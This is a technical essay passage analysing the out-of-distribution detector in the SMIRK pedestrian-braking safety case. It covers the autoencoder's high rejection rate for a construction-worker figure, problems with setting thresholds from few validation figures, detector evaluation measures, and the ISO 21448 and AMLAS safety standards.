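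Real driving data have the same problem. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test with daytime driving as the in-distribution data and 75,000 images of night driving as outliers. The images come from five-minute videos. At 25 frames per second, only ten videos are needed to supply all 75,000. If a detector recognised all ten as outliers, the upper bound on its miss rate for new night drives would still be 26%.

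### The rejected construction worker

The autoencoder also rejected real pedestrians, far more of them in verification than in the internal tests. The table shows counts for the images in which the pedestrian detector had correctly found the person.

| Figure | Data | Found correctly | Then rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in business casual | Internal | 67,470 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Woman in casual clothes | Internal | 67,479 | 11 | 0.02% |
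| Woman in business clothes | Verification | 67,495 | 13 | 0.02% |
| Child | Verification | 63,408 | 203 | 0.3% |
| Construction worker | Verification | 67,555 | 2,546 | 3.8% |

Of the 2,762 images rejected in verification, 2,546 show the construction worker. Borg and colleagues list this group as "males", but the worker is the only man in the verification data. They do not discuss why he was rejected so often. His work clothes may be the cause, since the three figures in the development data wear casual or business clothes. The autoencoder rejected the child much less often, so size seems to matter less, perhaps because the autoencoder receives every figure stretched to the same proportions.

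All the rejections happened within 50 m of the car, where braking is most urgent. At that range, the autoencoder increased the number of missed pedestrian images from 165 to 2,927. One of the published tables gives 2,972, but that is the number within 80 m, and the other tables are consistent with 2,927.

Borg and colleagues required the component to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, and its overall rate of 3.2% meets this limit. They checked the children separately, as the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of 0.81%. They did not publish the same calculation for the worker. Each pedestrian figure has about 30,700 images within 50 m, so the worker's 2,546 rejections alone give a miss rate of about 8.3%, which is above the limit.

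A second requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images within 80 m, the component misses the pedestrian at most once. Without the autoencoder, 0.13% of sequences had two or more misses, and with it 2.3% did. Borg and colleagues count the 2.3% as a pass because the limit in their results table is 3%, but the requirement as they originally state it allows only 1%, so the component meets the original requirement only without the autoencoder.

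These sequences also show that the rejections come in clusters. If the 2,762 rejections had been scattered at random over the images within 50 m, they would have added fewer than 1,000 sequences with two or more misses, but the actual number rose by about 3,300. Neighbouring images of the same figure look alike, so the autoencoder tends to reject several in a row. The permanent-rejection rule would also cause clusters if Borg and colleagues applied it in this test.

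Because of that rule, the number of affected runs matters more than the number of rejected images, but the paper does not report it. If the autoencoder rejected ten images of the worker in each affected run, about 255 of the 616 runs (41%) were affected. If it rejected 25 in each, about 100 runs (17%) were affected. Some of these rejections may have come too late to prevent braking.

The internal tests did not reveal this. Of the 21 images rejected in those tests, all showed a running figure, and 16 showed a figure partly outside the image. A developer would have concluded that the autoencoder had trouble with people at the edge of the image. But only 61 of the 2,762 images rejected in verification showed a person at the edge.

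### Three figures are a small validation set

The threshold of 0.004 is based on thousands of images of only three figures. The images are good evidence of how a given figure's score varies with distance, speed and direction, but the sample size for variation between figures is three.

Suppose that all eight figures are exchangeable and that one causes more false alarms than the others. It is equally likely to be any of the eight, so there is a 5/8 chance that it is one of the five missing from the development data. A developer should therefore expect one of the new figures to do worse than any of those used to set the threshold. Exchangeability is also a generous assumption, because Borg and colleagues chose the groups deliberately and kept the only child figure for verification.

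The earlier calculations for validation sets apply here, with figures in place of inputs. To keep the probability of a false alarm on a new figure at or below 5%, a developer would need at least 19 validation figures. Each figure would get a single score, such as its highest reconstruction error in any run, and the threshold would be the highest of these scores. The simulator's catalogue supplied only eight figures in total.

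With only three figures, cross-validation that leaves out one figure at a time would at least show how far a new figure's scores can lie above those of familiar figures. A large gap would be a reason to collect more figures before choosing a threshold.

SMIRK had to recognise construction workers as pedestrians from the beginning, but the data used to set the threshold included none. This problem differs from drift because the normal inputs did not change after the developers chose the threshold.

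### Measuring a score or testing a threshold

Three years before the safety case, Henriksson and colleagues proposed a standard way to evaluate such detectors, which they call supervisors. It consists of six pairs of in-distribution and outlier data, four plots and seven measures.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AUROC | Chance that an outlier scores higher than an in-distribution input |
| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against detection rate |
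| TPR05 | Detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate |
| P95 | Precision at a 95% detection rate |
| FNR95 | Miss rate at a 95% false alarm rate |
| CBPL | Share of inputs accepted when the classifier regains its original accuracy |
| CBFAD | Share of inputs accepted when the detector catches every outlier |

The last two measures concern the system as a whole. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 91.9% received equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet images, and every accepted outlier counted as an error. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, the detector had to reject 77% of all images before the accuracy on the rest returned to 91.9%. A detector that separated the two collections perfectly would have rejected only half. Any threshold that caught every outlier also rejected every CIFAR-10 image, so the CBFAD was zero.

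In another example, close to SMIRK, Henriksson and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a related type of network, on simulated images of a motorway in sunshine, then tested it on the same motorway in fog and on city streets. The AUROC and the other measures based on the order of the scores were 100% for both. The CBFAD was 0.50 for fog and 0.62 for the city, but the difference comes from the number of test images, not from the city being easier. If a detector separates the two groups perfectly, the CBFAD is the share of in-distribution images in the test. There were 788 of these, with 787 images of fog or 488 of the city, which gives 0.50 and 0.62.

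The plot of the scores showed the opposite, with city streets scoring much closer to the sunny motorway than fog did, so the city would need a more carefully placed threshold. Henriksson and colleagues use this example to argue for looking at the scores themselves as well as the summary measures.

Each of the seven measures either covers all thresholds or uses one chosen on the test data, so none tests a threshold that the developer chose in advance. They would therefore have done little to reveal SMIRK's problem. In verification, the threshold of 0.004 flagged every shape that reached the autoencoder and 1.4% of the correctly found pedestrians, so the AUROC on these images must be at least 98.6%. That looks excellent, yet the detector stops the car from braking for one in twelve images of a construction worker at close range.

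A later study gives another example of how much the results depend on the network. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers in three ways and used Tiny ImageNet as outliers. More accurate classifiers generally gave better detection. With the maximum softmax probability, the AUROC for a DenseNet rose from 82% to 87% as its accuracy rose from 90% to 95%. But when a change in the learning rate improved the accuracy of a VGG16 from 91.2% to 92.0%, the AUROC fell from 84% to 81%.

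In the extended version, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues added ODIN and more outliers. With the VGG16, ODIN had an AUROC of 88% on house numbers but only 5.5% on random noise, so it nearly always scored noise as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 photographs. With the DenseNet, the AUROC was 97% on house numbers and 95% on noise. They set ODIN's parameters once instead of tuning them for each network, which may explain part of the difference.

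Henriksson and colleagues also asked in 2019 that outliers not influence the design of a supervisor. SMIRK does not meet this condition, because the cylinder influenced the threshold, the 10 m limit and perhaps the choice of the image area. The tests were still fair because both later stages used new shapes. They measured how well choices made with cylinders work for other shapes, much as OD-test does with a third dataset.

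### What the safety standards ask for

Two standards for road vehicles cover different types of hazard. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, which was still in development when Borg and colleagues did their work, covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough, for example because it mistakes a pyramid for a pedestrian. The SMIRK safety case deals only with the second type. RISE assumes that everything else about the system complies with ISO 26262.

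ISO 21448 uses the word "validation" differently from the machine-learning literature. In the standard, verification means testing the system in hazardous scenarios that the developers already know, and validation means searching for unknown ones and estimating how likely the system is to meet them. Validation in this sense does not involve choosing a threshold on a validation set.

For the machine-learning evidence, Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York with six stages and 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS requires the separate verification data, but developers must decide how much evidence is enough. Borg and colleagues conclude that they have enough for SMIRK's narrow use.

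Their tests of the complete system support this to some extent. They ran 13 scenarios with shapes and 25 with pedestrians, then repeated all of them with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios it always began to brake at the first opportunity, and it avoided a collision in all but two, where the pedestrian started within 20 m of the moving car. Four of the scenarios featured the construction worker, and all eight of these tests, including the repetitions, were successful. If the autoencoder prevented braking for the worker in one encounter out of ten, eight independent tests would still all succeed 43% of the time.

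The evidence on ghost braking is hard to extend beyond the simulator. The specification allows no objects on the road except one pedestrian, but the shapes stand for objects that might appear anyway. Borg and colleagues say that an animal or a traffic cone might cause ghost braking, but they tested neither. They acknowledge that a simulator limits the variety of such objects, because a developer has to add each one.

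To claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of object types cause ghost braking, a developer would need to test 59 types without a failure. These types would also have to be a random sample of what cars encounter. More runs with the same shapes, or a higher frame rate, would not help.

SMIRK's permanent rejections rely on there being only one object. With several, the system would have to track each one reliably, or it could fail to brake for a person next to a rejected object. *PCICF* (2025) extends the SMIRK data to situations where several people cross the road, to classify them and support incident analysis.

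The construction worker also shows that verification data no longer provide an independent test once developers act on the results. Borg and colleagues could raise the threshold or add construction workers to the training data, but the test result would then have influenced the design. They have already used all eight figures and all five shapes, so an independent test of the revised system would need new ones.
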